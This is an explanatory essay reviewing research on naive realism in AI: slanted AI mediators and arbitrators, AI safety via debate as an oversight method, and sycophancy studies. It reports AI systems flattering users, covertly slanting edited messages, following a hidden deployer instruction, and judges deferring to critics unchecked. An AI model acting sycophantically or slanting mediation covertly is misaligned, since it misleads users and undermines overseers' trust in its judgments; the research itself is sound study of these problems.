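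The researchers excluded edits that reversed a post's position, since its writer would be unlikely to share them, but all the models still introduced slants. Google's Gemma 3 12B moved posts toward "in favor" on every subject except atheism. The subjects included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so this looks more like a tendency to make posts more positive than a political bias. Polishing an angry attack may soften it regardless of its target.

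Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked the models for their own opinions. Across models and subjects, stated opinions and the slant of the edits correlated at .41, so one accounts for only about 17 percent of the variation in the other. On atheism, models expressed a positive opinion when asked but tended to edit posts against it. A mediator's stated stance therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will reword a message, and checking the rewording itself would be safer.

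Small slants could add up. In a simplified version of the researchers' mathematical model, each edit pulls an opinion toward a fixed point ν:

edited opinion = m × original opinion + (1 − m) × ν

People then form new opinions by combining their original view, with weight λ, and the edited opinions they read. If everyone is equally stubborn, everyone's posts go through the model, and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the average opinion eventually shifts by

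(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × average slant of the first edits

Suppose the average opinion starts at 0.40, ν is 0.70, m is 0.8 and λ is 0.3. The first edits add 0.2 × (0.70 − 0.40) = 0.06. Multiplying this by 0.7 / 0.44, or about 1.6, gives an eventual shift of about 0.10. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 accounts, the shift was up to 8.9 times the initial slant.

Two people who communicate only through an AI mediator are a very small network of this kind. The amplification is a prediction, though, because the opinions were simulated, and real people might notice the edits and object.

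A slant can also come from whoever deploys the model. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined a feature on the social network X that uses xAI's Grok to explain posts. Across 39 posts on each side of the abortion debate, Grok's explanations supported pro-life posts about 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones. Most of that gap disappeared when the researchers removed one instruction telling Grok to challenge mainstream narratives. The parties to a dispute usually couldn't see such an instruction. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that European Union law probably doesn't prohibit slants of this kind.

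### The untested step

These experiments show that models can change the meaning of messages and that groups can decide differently when a model takes part, but not that naive realism causes either effect. A model could make posts more cheerful, repeat an odd proposal or follow a company's instruction without judging anyone who disagrees with it.

An experimenter could adapt the direct test of bias attribution to mediation. Two copies of a model, trained to take opposite stances on the phone ban, would mediate the same dispute and privately rate both sides. If each copy rated the side that disagreed with it lower, and its proposals also favored the side that agreed with it, naive realism would be a plausible cause.

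The stance could still have produced the ratings and the proposals separately. To rule that out, an experimenter could use Kennedy and Pronin's method and give a mediator false evidence that one side was biased, then check whether the mediator's summaries and proposals became less fair to that side.

### How neutral does the mediator look?

Parties to a dispute may also treat their own view of the mediator as objective. Vallone, Ross and Lepper expected people to accuse even impartial referees of bias, so complaints alone don't show that a mediator is biased.

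Complaints are better evidence of a slant when both sides report the *same* one. In *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, Harrison (2025) reports that Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed more than 10,000 Americans answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left. If this were purely a hostile media effect, Democrats would have seen a slant to the right. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, so partisanship may have exaggerated a slant that was already there.

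People rated OpenAI's models the most left-leaning, with a perceived slant four times that of Google's. xAI's models came second, despite the company's promises of unbiased answers. Average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. These models are now old, so the ranking may have changed.

When Westwood and his colleagues prompted models to be neutral, people found the answers less biased and trusted them more. Hall warns that an answer can seem neutral and still be factually wrong, and that neutrality may reinforce the status quo.

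Looking neutral also seems to make a model more persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to change the minds of 2,144 Americans who each held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favored the political party they opposed. A stronger version of the warning also linked OpenAI's chief executive to that party and showed him with one of its leaders.

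Without a warning, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With a warning that the model was biased against the person's own side, it fell by 0.86 points, a 28 percent reduction in persuasion (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 40 percent). The share of people who completely reversed their view was 34.4 percent without the warning and 22.1 percent with it. A general statement that models have biases, which companies try to correct, reduced persuasion less.

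People who received the stronger warning wrote more and argued more. That could be healthy if a mediator is slanted, but here ChatGPT was defending what most economists think, so the warning made people harder to correct. DiGiuseppe and Robison studied persuasion, where the model openly argues for a position. People might resist a mediator's suggestions less, or more if they think it favors the other party.

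In the charity experiment, people preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but participants' shares of the conversation remained about as unequal. Parisi and colleagues also found that people trusted the process more in the same conditions where the facilitators shifted the money.

Appearing neutral can hide a mediator's influence, and there is less evidence that it helps people settle. It may still be worthwhile, because a party who distrusts the mediator can leave. But satisfaction surveys are a poor way to check for slant. Better checks would be to mediate the same dispute with the parties' positions swapped, or to let each party approve the mediator's summary of its case before the other party reads it.

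### AI arbitrators in use

Arbitration services are further along in using AI. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA-ICDR) launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone. The association says a human arbitrator revises each outcome if necessary and must authorize it.

Faegre Drinker's *use of ai in arbitral institutions* explains that the AI summarizes both parties' submissions and lets the parties check the summary. It then analyzes the evidence and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises and finalizes. The association trained the system on arbitrators' reasoning in more than 1,500 construction cases. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* adds that a human handles the case from the start unless both parties agree to use the AI. The service began with low-value claims, and the association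 planned to extend it to other industries and larger claims in 2026.

A model's stance has less room to affect the outcome here than in a dispute about phones in schools, because a contract and the law determine much of what counts as a good argument. Letting the parties check the summary is a sensible safeguard, since they are likely to notice if the AI has left out their best point. The AI's judgment of which side has the stronger case is harder to check. A human arbitrator who starts from a finished draft may accept its view of what is reasonable without noticing. Having arbitrators decide a sample of cases before they see the draft would show how often the draft changes their minds.

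Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian court, in an apparently novel decision, set aside an arbitration award because of overreliance on AI. The article asks how anyone would detect such overreliance in an award without glaring errors such as hallucinations.

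## What does this mean for oversight by debate?

An AI system can give an answer that its human supervisor can't check, such as a very long computer program. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a human or a weaker model decides who is right. Debate needs a judge who will change their mind in response to a good argument, and naive realists are bad at doing this.

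No published debate experiment seems to have tested naive realism itself, but several have tested the related question of how much the outcome depends on what the judge or the debaters thought beforehand.

### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method as a game:

1. Both systems receive a question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements.
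4. A judge reads the exchange and picks the side that said the most true and useful things.
5. Only one side can win, and training rewards winning.

In their example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The judge only has to decide whether two weeks is soon enough, rather than compare every destination.

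Debate assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a strong opponent will find the flaw in a false answer, and honesty becomes the best way to win. Irving and colleagues say that whether the assumption holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

They illustrate the idea with a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to 100. The answer is 25, but suppose Alice says 26. Bob asks her to split the total, and she says 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. Bob says the second figure is wrong, so she splits that range too. After at most seven splits, she is defending a claim about a single number, such as "91 is prime". The judge divides 91 by 7, gets 13, and Bob wins.

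In theory, perfect debaters could help a judge who can only do quick calculations settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy for debates with human judges. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a known obstacle is that a debater can sometimes make a dishonest argument that the opponent can't refute efficiently.

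### Where naive realism would do harm

Suppose a judge initially thinks answer A has an 80 percent chance of being right, which is odds of 4 to 1. The debate then produces evidence that is six times as likely to turn up if B is right. A fair judge would multiply:

odds of A = 4 × 1/6 ≈ 0.67

A now has a 40 percent chance of being right, so the judge should choose B. A naive realist judge might assume that anyone arguing for B must be biased or confused, and so treat the same evidence as only twice as likely if B is right as if A is right. The odds of A are then 4 × 1/2 = 2, a 67 percent chance, and the judge still chooses A.

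Both judges started with the same opinion. A judge shows naive realism if it discounts evidence because it comes from the other side, not if it merely has a strong first opinion. An experiment that only shows judges sticking to their first opinions can't distinguish naive realism from a strong first opinion.

A debater's naive realism could also matter. Carro and colleagues point out that lying means saying something you believe is false, so a debater who sincerely believes an error may argue for it as effectively as an opponent argues for the truth. Debaters do tend to be overconfident, and both sides often expect to win. Sincere errors are more dangerous when the judge has no way to check them. If the judge can check whether 91 is prime, Alice loses the argument whether she was lying or believed what she said.

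### Arguing for and against one's own stance

Carro and colleagues tested the premise on the 145 subjective questions mentioned earlier, on which all four of their debaters had stable stances. These came from a set of 300, made up of 250 moral scenarios and 50 contentious matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku. All five models are now old. Every pair of debaters faced each other, with three turns each of about 200 words.

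Before some of the debates, a model chose which side to defend. The prompt described a judge whose outlook the researchers had designed to clash with the model's stance. For a model that put duty above revenge, for example, the judge was a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side this judge seemed likely to favor, but they rarely switched when the prompt didn't describe the judge.

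The instructions told the models to win, so switching says little about how firmly they held their stances. It does suggest that they didn't expect their own answer to persuade every reasonable judge, as a naive realist might. (The real judge had no persona, and its instructions were to be analytical and objective.)

The models were more persuasive when the side they argued matched their own stance. Carro and colleagues measured this with Elo ratings, which chess also uses:

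chance that debater 1 beats debater 2 = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Here E₁ and E₂ are the debaters' ratings. In one format, o3's rating was 111 and Gemini's was −88, which gives o3 a 76 percent chance of winning. It won 80 percent of their debates. The researchers then rated each model as two separate players, one arguing for its own stance and one arguing against it. All four models had a higher rating when arguing for their own stance.

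Carro and colleagues take this as support for the premise, but the models' stances may have been easier to defend. Some of the questions were hardly contested, such as whether a judge should accept a bribe or whether a personal trainer should claim certifications they don't have. Keeping only questions with stable answers probably made such questions more common.

The models also seem to have agreed with one another often. When obeying the law conflicted with keeping a promise, for instance, they consistently chose the law. If all four models oppose bribery, any model that argues against it is defending its own stance, and may win because bribery is hard to defend. A better test would use questions that divide the models, and check whether a model that favors A argues for A better than a model that favors B does.

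The ratings of individual arguments pointed the other way. GPT-5-chat compared arguments that each model had written for and against that model's own stance on a question. It tended to rate the arguments *against* that stance as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending something you don't believe takes more effort and produces a more elaborate case, as it does for human liars. A model might also need to argue more carefully when its side is harder to defend.

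The kind of argument that scored higher for quality also lost more often, which we would not expect if Haiku was choosing the better-argued side. But a judge can reasonably reject a clear, well-sourced argument because of what it defends, such as taking a bribe. The ratings and the verdicts also came from different models, which may have different standards.

### Did the judge already have an answer?

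Haiku judged each question many times, with different models arguing. Carro and colleagues used two debate formats. In simultaneous debates, each side wrote its argument for the round without seeing the other's. In sequential debates, the second debater saw the first one's argument before writing, and usually won more often as a result. The researchers also used consultancy, in which one AI system argues one side and answers the judge's questions.

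The table shows how often Haiku's verdict on a question went to the side it chose more often on that question. The last column gives the average for a judge that tossed a coin, which is above 50 percent because one side usually comes up more often by chance.

| | Verdicts per question | Haiku's more common verdict (percent) | Coin-tossing judge (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7 | 64 |
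| Sequential debate | 12 | 85.9 | 61 |
| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5 | 58 |

Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. That is plausible, but a judge with no prior opinion could have produced the same results. If the case against bribery is much stronger, a fair judge will choose it nearly every time, whoever argues for it. The researchers never asked Haiku for its own answer before the debates, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

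The consultancy sessions are more informative. The consultants argued for each side in half of the sessions, so a judge that always believed them would have scored 50 percent. Haiku must often have rejected the only case it heard, probably by drawing on its training. That is sensible on bribery, but on a truly contested question it could mean that the judge is using its own stance as the standard.

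Showing the same debates to judges with opposite stances, as in the tests proposed earlier, would reveal how much the judge's stance matters.

### People judging factual claims

Other researchers have used questions with known answers to see whether debate brings judges closer to the truth. They usually compare debate with consultancy, a baseline from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), people and models in earlier experiments judged more accurately with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

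In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested judges with strong opinions. They recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. The judges assessed claims such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones. They answered before and after questioning one or two copies of GPT-4o over three rounds. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

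| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Skeptical judges | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

Debate helped both mainstream judges and skeptics by about 7 points. Its advantage over consultancy was clear for mainstream judges, but for skeptics it could have been due to chance.

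The skeptics were also nearly as accurate as the mainstream judges to begin with. A mainstream judge who assumed that skeptics would get the facts wrong would have been mistaken about these claims. (The researchers chose claims whose false versions sounded plausible, so they aren't a fair sample of what the two groups disagree about.)

Judges in consultancy often changed their first answers. They kept a correct answer only 49 percent of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one, and they switched from a wrong answer 75 percent of the time when the consultant argued for the right one. The main problem with consultancy was that judges gave up correct answers too easily. Mainstream judges did this in 22.9 percent of consultancy sessions but only 8.6 percent of debates, where one debater defended the judge's first answer.

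Some of debate's advantage over consultancy may come from having better and more practised judges. The consultancy sessions came first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, partly because they had engaged thoughtfully. The researchers also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer sharply lowered these judges' accuracy, while debate gave steadier results.

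In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose subjects on which people were likely to have weaker opinions, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, such as that humans have built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound, or that they haven't. They then chose between two specific statements, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it only funded research into them. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, they chose again.

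Among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Accuracy rose from 20.0 to 44.4 percent among those who began with a false general belief, and from 61.7 to 70.2 percent among those who began with a true one, although neither change was statistically significant on its own. The result is encouraging, but 57.6 percent isn't far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

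For the 80 people who questioned a consultant instead, hearing one side raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 but did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

### AI judges with assigned beliefs

Debate helped AI judges less. Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but the other four proprietary models showed no reliable change, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent. These models already knew most of the answers, so debate could help them only a little.

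Carro and colleagues studied judges who start out wrong by writing a true or false general belief into the prompt. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on the specific questions.

| Assigned belief | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 91.4 | 93.4 | 92.0 | 75.0 |
| False | 13.1 | 8.1 | 11.0 | 21.0 |

After a debate, Claude's answers moved further toward the belief it had been given. These shifts were small enough to be due to chance, but they were larger when the final question concerned a different aspect of the same topic. In that case, accuracy rose from 88.9 to 96.5 percent when the belief was true and fell from 14.7 to 5.6 percent when it was false.

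In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper reported something similar in people. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed evidence about it, and both sides became more convinced of their own view.

But the prompt gave Claude its beliefs and told it to answer authentically from the assigned perspective and change its view only for sufficiently strong reasons, so it may have been playing a stubborn person. Its confidence also fell slightly after the debates, unlike that of the people in the 1979 study. GPT-5.2 likewise became less accurate when it had a false belief, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5 to 20.2 percent.

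Assigned beliefs don't always make a judge worse, either. In Rahman and colleagues' study, GPT-4o was right 78.5 percent of the time after a debate when it played the real participants, including the skeptics, and the debaters knew whom it was playing, compared with 69.8 percent without a persona. Carro and colleagues suggest the two studies differ in how strongly the assigned beliefs overrode what the models knew.

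A panel of judges may help correct one judge's mistaken belief when the judges are people. The majority vote in groups of three people was right 43.1 percent of the time before the debates and 62.5 percent after them. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did worse when they discussed their verdicts. A copy that alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8 percent of the time, while a copy that alone had the wrong answer corrected it 17.7 percent of the time. Discussion helped panels of seven that mixed different models and personas, raising accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent.

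### Debate as a source of training reward

Developers can also use a judge's verdicts as rewards in post-training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate makes those verdicts more accurate on programming problems and logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Unlike in most debate experiments, neither debater had to defend an answer it thought was wrong.

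The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for spotting correct solutions and one for spotting incorrect ones. Each is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge approves all 100. Its accuracy is 60 percent, but its macro-F1 is only 0.375, the average of its F1 scores for correct solutions (0.75) and incorrect ones (0).

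Compared with consultancy, debate raised macro-F1 by about 7 to 16 points in three of five debater-judge pairings and made no reliable difference in the other two. Where it helped, judges approved fewer wrong solutions. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

Unlike the other pairings, the successful ones had a critic that was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and a judge that checked the critic's claims. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B judged alone or with only the proposer's arguments, it did its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic present, that fell to 16 to 31 percent, because the judge mostly summarised the critic's disagreement. Like a naive realist, it failed to check whether the critic was right, though it didn't accuse the critic of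 bias.

Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. They measured the accuracy of the rewards but didn't train a model on them. They also leave open whether the results apply to subjects where nobody can run a test.

### Facts and values

When a critic says a program fails on a certain input, the judge can check the claim by working through that input. But two people arguing about vegetarianism may agree on every fact and still disagree about how much animal suffering matters. No similar check can resolve that disagreement, so the judge's own priorities settle the debate.

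A judge can decide a debate about where to go on vacation by their own preferences, because the judge is the one going. If a judge does the same on abortion or prison sentences, the verdict depends on who judges. Language models often take sides when they judge questions that they themselves call debatable. Debate's premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie is also harder to apply to these questions, since both debaters may be sincere and neither may be refutable.

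Researchers also can't calculate accuracy without an answer key. Carro and colleagues left subjective questions out of their 2026 study for this reason. They write that a debate might change a judge's opinion on such a question, but the change wouldn't necessarily be an improvement. A judge who becomes less sure that abortion should be legal may be showing an open mind, or may have been talked out of a sound view.

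Researchers could still measure whether a judge treats both sides alike. They could add equally strong evidence to one side of a debate and then to the other, and compare how far each addition moves the judge. They should measure the shifts in log-odds, because a judge that is already 95 percent sure has little room to move in probability. If evidence for the judge's own side moves it three times as far, the judge is discounting the other side's evidence. Researchers can establish this without deciding who is right about abortion.

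Many disputes mix facts with values. Debate could help answer the factual question of whether banning phones at school raises test scores, but it is up to parents to decide how much that matters compared with being able to reach their children. Someone still has to separate the facts from the values, and a naive realist is likely to mistake their own values for facts.

The difference matters most for training. A judge that chooses the same side 85 percent of the time looks like a dependable source of rewards. Developers can check whether its verdicts on programming problems are correct, but on abortion they could be training models to adopt the judge's stance, and they couldn't tell this from its consistency.

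## Is sycophancy the opposite of naive realism?

Sycophancy means shifting an answer toward what the user appears to believe or want to hear. It looks like the opposite of naive realism, because a naive realist keeps their view when someone disagrees and a sycophant drops it.

But sycophancy and naive realism can also occur together. A naive realist treats one view of a dispute as the objective one, and that view could be the user's. A model would be both sycophantic and naively realist if it adopted the user's account of a quarrel, presented it as what happened, and attributed the other person's objections to bias.

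### One quarrel, two conversations

Suppose Ruth and Maya rent a holiday cottage together. Maya drops out a week before the trip, and Ruth thinks Maya should still pay her half. In separate conversations, each asks the same model who is right. When a stranger describes the quarrel, the model sides with Ruth.

| | What the model tells Ruth | What it tells Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Naive realist | You are right, and Maya is making excuses. | You are wrong, and you are making excuses. |
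| Sycophant that only yields | You are right, though Maya has her reasons. | You are right, though Ruth has her reasons. |
| Sycophant that treats the user's account as objective | You are right, and Maya is making excuses. | You are right, and Ruth only cares about the money. |

Both sycophants give the same verdicts, so counting verdicts can show that a model yields, but not whether it treats the absent person as biased. A model might also clear both women because it thinks neither did anything wrong.

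### Clearing both sides

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, ran this kind of test on 1,591 quarrels from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where readers vote on who is at fault. In each case they had sided with the person who posted. GPT-4o rewrote the story from the other person's side, and 11 models judged the narrator of each version separately. The score is

score = pairs in which the model clears both narrators / all pairs

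The average was 48 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 15 percent, GPT-5 scored 22, GPT-4o scored 40 and Llama 3 8B scored 68. In one quarrel, a mother told her daughter, "You know nothing, you are young and stupid." GPT-4o cleared both the mother and the daughter, while Gemini blamed the mother both times.

General leniency may explain part of this. A model that cleared 69 percent of narrators at random, regardless of their stories, would clear both sides in about 48 percent of pairs (0.69²), which would give it a score of 48 percent. When the researchers rewrote the stories in the third person, so that the narrator was no longer the user, GPT-4o's score fell only from 40 to 35 percent, and Llama 3.3 70B's hardly changed. The models may tend not to blame anyone, or the rewritten stories may have kept the narrator's slant.

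The test also depends on how well GPT-4o retold the stories, because if a retelling leaves out what someone did wrong, it is reasonable for a model to clear them. Wang (2026) found in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* that 52 percent of the retold versions had lost important details. Using only the faithful versions lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points.

Comparing a model's reply to a user with its verdict as an outside judge gives more direct evidence of yielding. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) made this comparison with Reddit posts. When two models cleared the poster as outside judges, they blamed the poster in their replies only 4.0 and 3.5 percent of the time. Changes in the poster's favor were substantially more common.

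The problem persists in newer models, and its frequency depends on how people access them. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) tested 1,000 of the pairs both through the API, which researchers normally use, and on the public websites. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model cleared both sides.

| | API | Website |
|---|---|---|
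| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82 | 43 |

For three of the four models, studies that use the API would understate how often the public gets this treatment. Klem and Peters suggest that companies add instructions to their websites to make the models warmer, but their experiment couldn't test this.

### What happens to the absent person?

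The verdicts were single labels, so they don't show how a model explains the other person's behavior. Cheng and Yu's team also collected full replies and had GPT-4o check whether each one accepted the narrator's framing of the situation. On average, the models accepted both narrators' framings in 76 percent of the pairs. GPT-5 did so in 81 percent, although it cleared both narrators in only 22 percent. A model can therefore give consistent verdicts when it has to choose and still accept each person's framing without question when it gives advice.

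GPT-4o may have overcounted acceptance in Klem and Peters' study. Two people checked 100 of the replies, and one found acceptance in 31 percent and the other in 36 percent, compared with GPT-4o's 53 percent.

In one of those replies, DeepSeek adopted the user's account. The user had asked whether it was wrong to dislike a best friend's closeness to the user's ex-boyfriend, and Reddit readers had thought it was. DeepSeek replied that "there is an unspoken 'code,' and your friend is currently breaking it", which turns the user's grievance into a rule that everyone supposedly knows. Still, DeepSeek accused the friend of disloyalty, not of bias.

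Advice like this affects how people see their own quarrels. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined being at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either affirmed or criticized what they had done. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model for eight rounds. On a seven-point scale, people who got the sycophantic advice rated themselves 2.04 points more in the right in the imagined quarrels and 1.04 points more in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45 and 0.49 points.

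Criticism may cause part of the difference by making people doubt themselves, rather than flattery causing all of it. The later studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) address this by comparing a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that presents several perspectives.

The sycophantic replies in the 2025 experiments were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective. They seem to have ignored the other person more than attacked them. Ignoring someone is milder than accusing them of bias, but it resembles how Pronin's students mostly withheld credit from peers they disagreed with.

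None of these studies measured how biased the models thought the absent person was. An experimenter could ask the model to rate both people's bias in each conversation, and then calculate

bias against the absent person = ½ × [(Maya's rating − Ruth's rating, in Ruth's conversation) + (Ruth's rating − Maya's rating, in Maya's conversation)]

If the model always rates Maya 2 points more biased than Ruth, the two differences cancel and the result is 0. If it rates whoever is absent 2 points more biased, the result is 2, and the model is treating each user's account as objective.

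### Who the user is and what the user thinks

In politics, a model can respond to a user's opinion or to the kind of person the user seems to be. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated the two. They asked 13 models to comment on 450 short, neutral news items about American policy. Some prompts added a description of the user's political type, such as "Committed Conservatives", some added an opinion without saying who held it, and some added both. Three LLM judges scored the replies from −10 (left) to 10 (right). For each kind of information,

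susceptibility = average shift with right-leaning information − average shift with left-leaning information

If right-leaning opinions move a model 4 points to the right and left-leaning ones move it 3 points to the left, its susceptibility to opinions is 4 − (−3) = 7.

The models that followed opinions most tended to follow identity least (a rank correlation of −0.76). Llama 3.3 70B scored 10.3 for opinions and 4.6 for identity. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 15.8 for identity but −5.2 for opinions, so it moved *away* from what the user said. When a user described as a committed conservative expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi's reply moved 6.9 points to the right. It seems to have answered the conservative it expected and not the person who had just disagreed with that stereotype. (The judges agreed less with one another on replies to prompts with both kinds of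 information, so that figure is uncertain.)

Fu and colleagues also had the judges flag replies that ignored trade-offs and treated one position as the only defensible one. The share of such replies rose from 18 percent with no information about the user to 30 percent with only the user's identity and 38 percent with only the user's opinion. The share that left out one side's facts rose from 9 to 20 and 28 percent across the same three conditions.

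This is the best sign so far that sycophancy and naive realism can occur together, since most models moved toward the user's opinion and also became more likely to present one side as the only reasonable one. But the flags don't record which side the reply favored. Treating a position as the only defensible one also isn't the same as calling its opponents biased, although it leaves few other explanations for why they disagree.

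### Where models move and where they hold

A model that declines to answer hasn't changed its stance, but many studies score a refusal as a neutral answer. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) counted refusals separately in 7,500 conversations with six systems. Scripted users first revealed their opinion on a topic in small talk, then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Replies that only laid out both sides counted as refusals.

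The table shows how often each system refused to answer about abortion, and how far its answers shifted between users at opposite extremes of opinion. The shifts are on a scale from 0 to 10 and exclude refusals.

| | Refusals on abortion (percent) | Shift on abortion | Shift on pineapple pizza | Shift on climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
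| Grok 4.3 | 85 | 2.9 | 8.7 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76 | 6.1 | 6.7 | 0.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | – | 7.6 | 0.8 |

All six systems shifted toward the user's view on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. On climate change, four of the six gave all users nearly the same answer. Grok shifted toward skeptics' views, taking their side outright in about a quarter of its answers to them, and Gemma often declined to answer skeptics. All six condemned Nazism as firmly to users who sympathized with it as to other users.

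On abortion, the shifts are less certain for every system except GPT-5.5, because they come from the minority of answers that took a position. Refusal rates also sometimes varied with the user's politics. Claude took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users but in only about 3 percent to everyone else. Counting refusals as neutral would have made Claude appear to treat everyone alike.

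The pattern also varied by dispute. On Catalan independence, DeepSeek answered most users and moved toward their views, Claude refused 96 percent of the time, and Grok leaned against independence whatever the user thought. The users who discussed abortion were also asked about gun control, which they hadn't brought up. Only Grok's answers on guns followed the opinions those users had expressed on abortion.

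According to Timoneda's summary, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* that language models showed two to three times as much sycophancy after several rounds of argument as after a direct question.

The same model gives in to users about pizza, refuses to take a side on abortion and holds firm on Nazism, so sycophancy and firmness aren't opposite ends of one trait on which each model has a fixed place. Holding firm on climate change isn't naive realism, because the evidence supports the answer. The harder cases are disputes that a model has learned to treat as settled even though informed people disagree.

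### The chatbot that agrees seems unbiased

The clearest naive realism in this research is the user's. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje and his colleagues had Americans discuss divisive subjects with chatbots that the researchers had told either to validate people's views or to challenge them. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the three experiments:

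- 1,083 people talked to GPT-4o about gun control. Some of them got a version without special instructions, and a control group talked about cats and dogs.
- 1,019 people talked to GPT-5 about abortion, immigration or universal healthcare.
- 1,183 people talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. Some of these chatbots supplied facts, and others only validated or disagreed.

People tended to see the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. Both were following instructions to take a side, so a fair observer should have found both slanted. As with the Beirut coverage, people treated their own view as neutral.

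Talking to a chatbot that agreed with them also made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while talking to one that disagreed had the opposite effect. In the third experiment, one-sided facts caused most of the change in attitudes, and validation caused most of the enjoyment. A chatbot that stopped validating people could therefore still make their attitudes more extreme by choosing which facts to mention.

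Those facts don't have to be false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to find the rule behind some number sequences, which was that the numbers were even. An ordinary GPT chatbot behaved just like one instructed to supply examples that fitted the user's guess. People found the rule nearly five times as often when they saw random even numbers instead.

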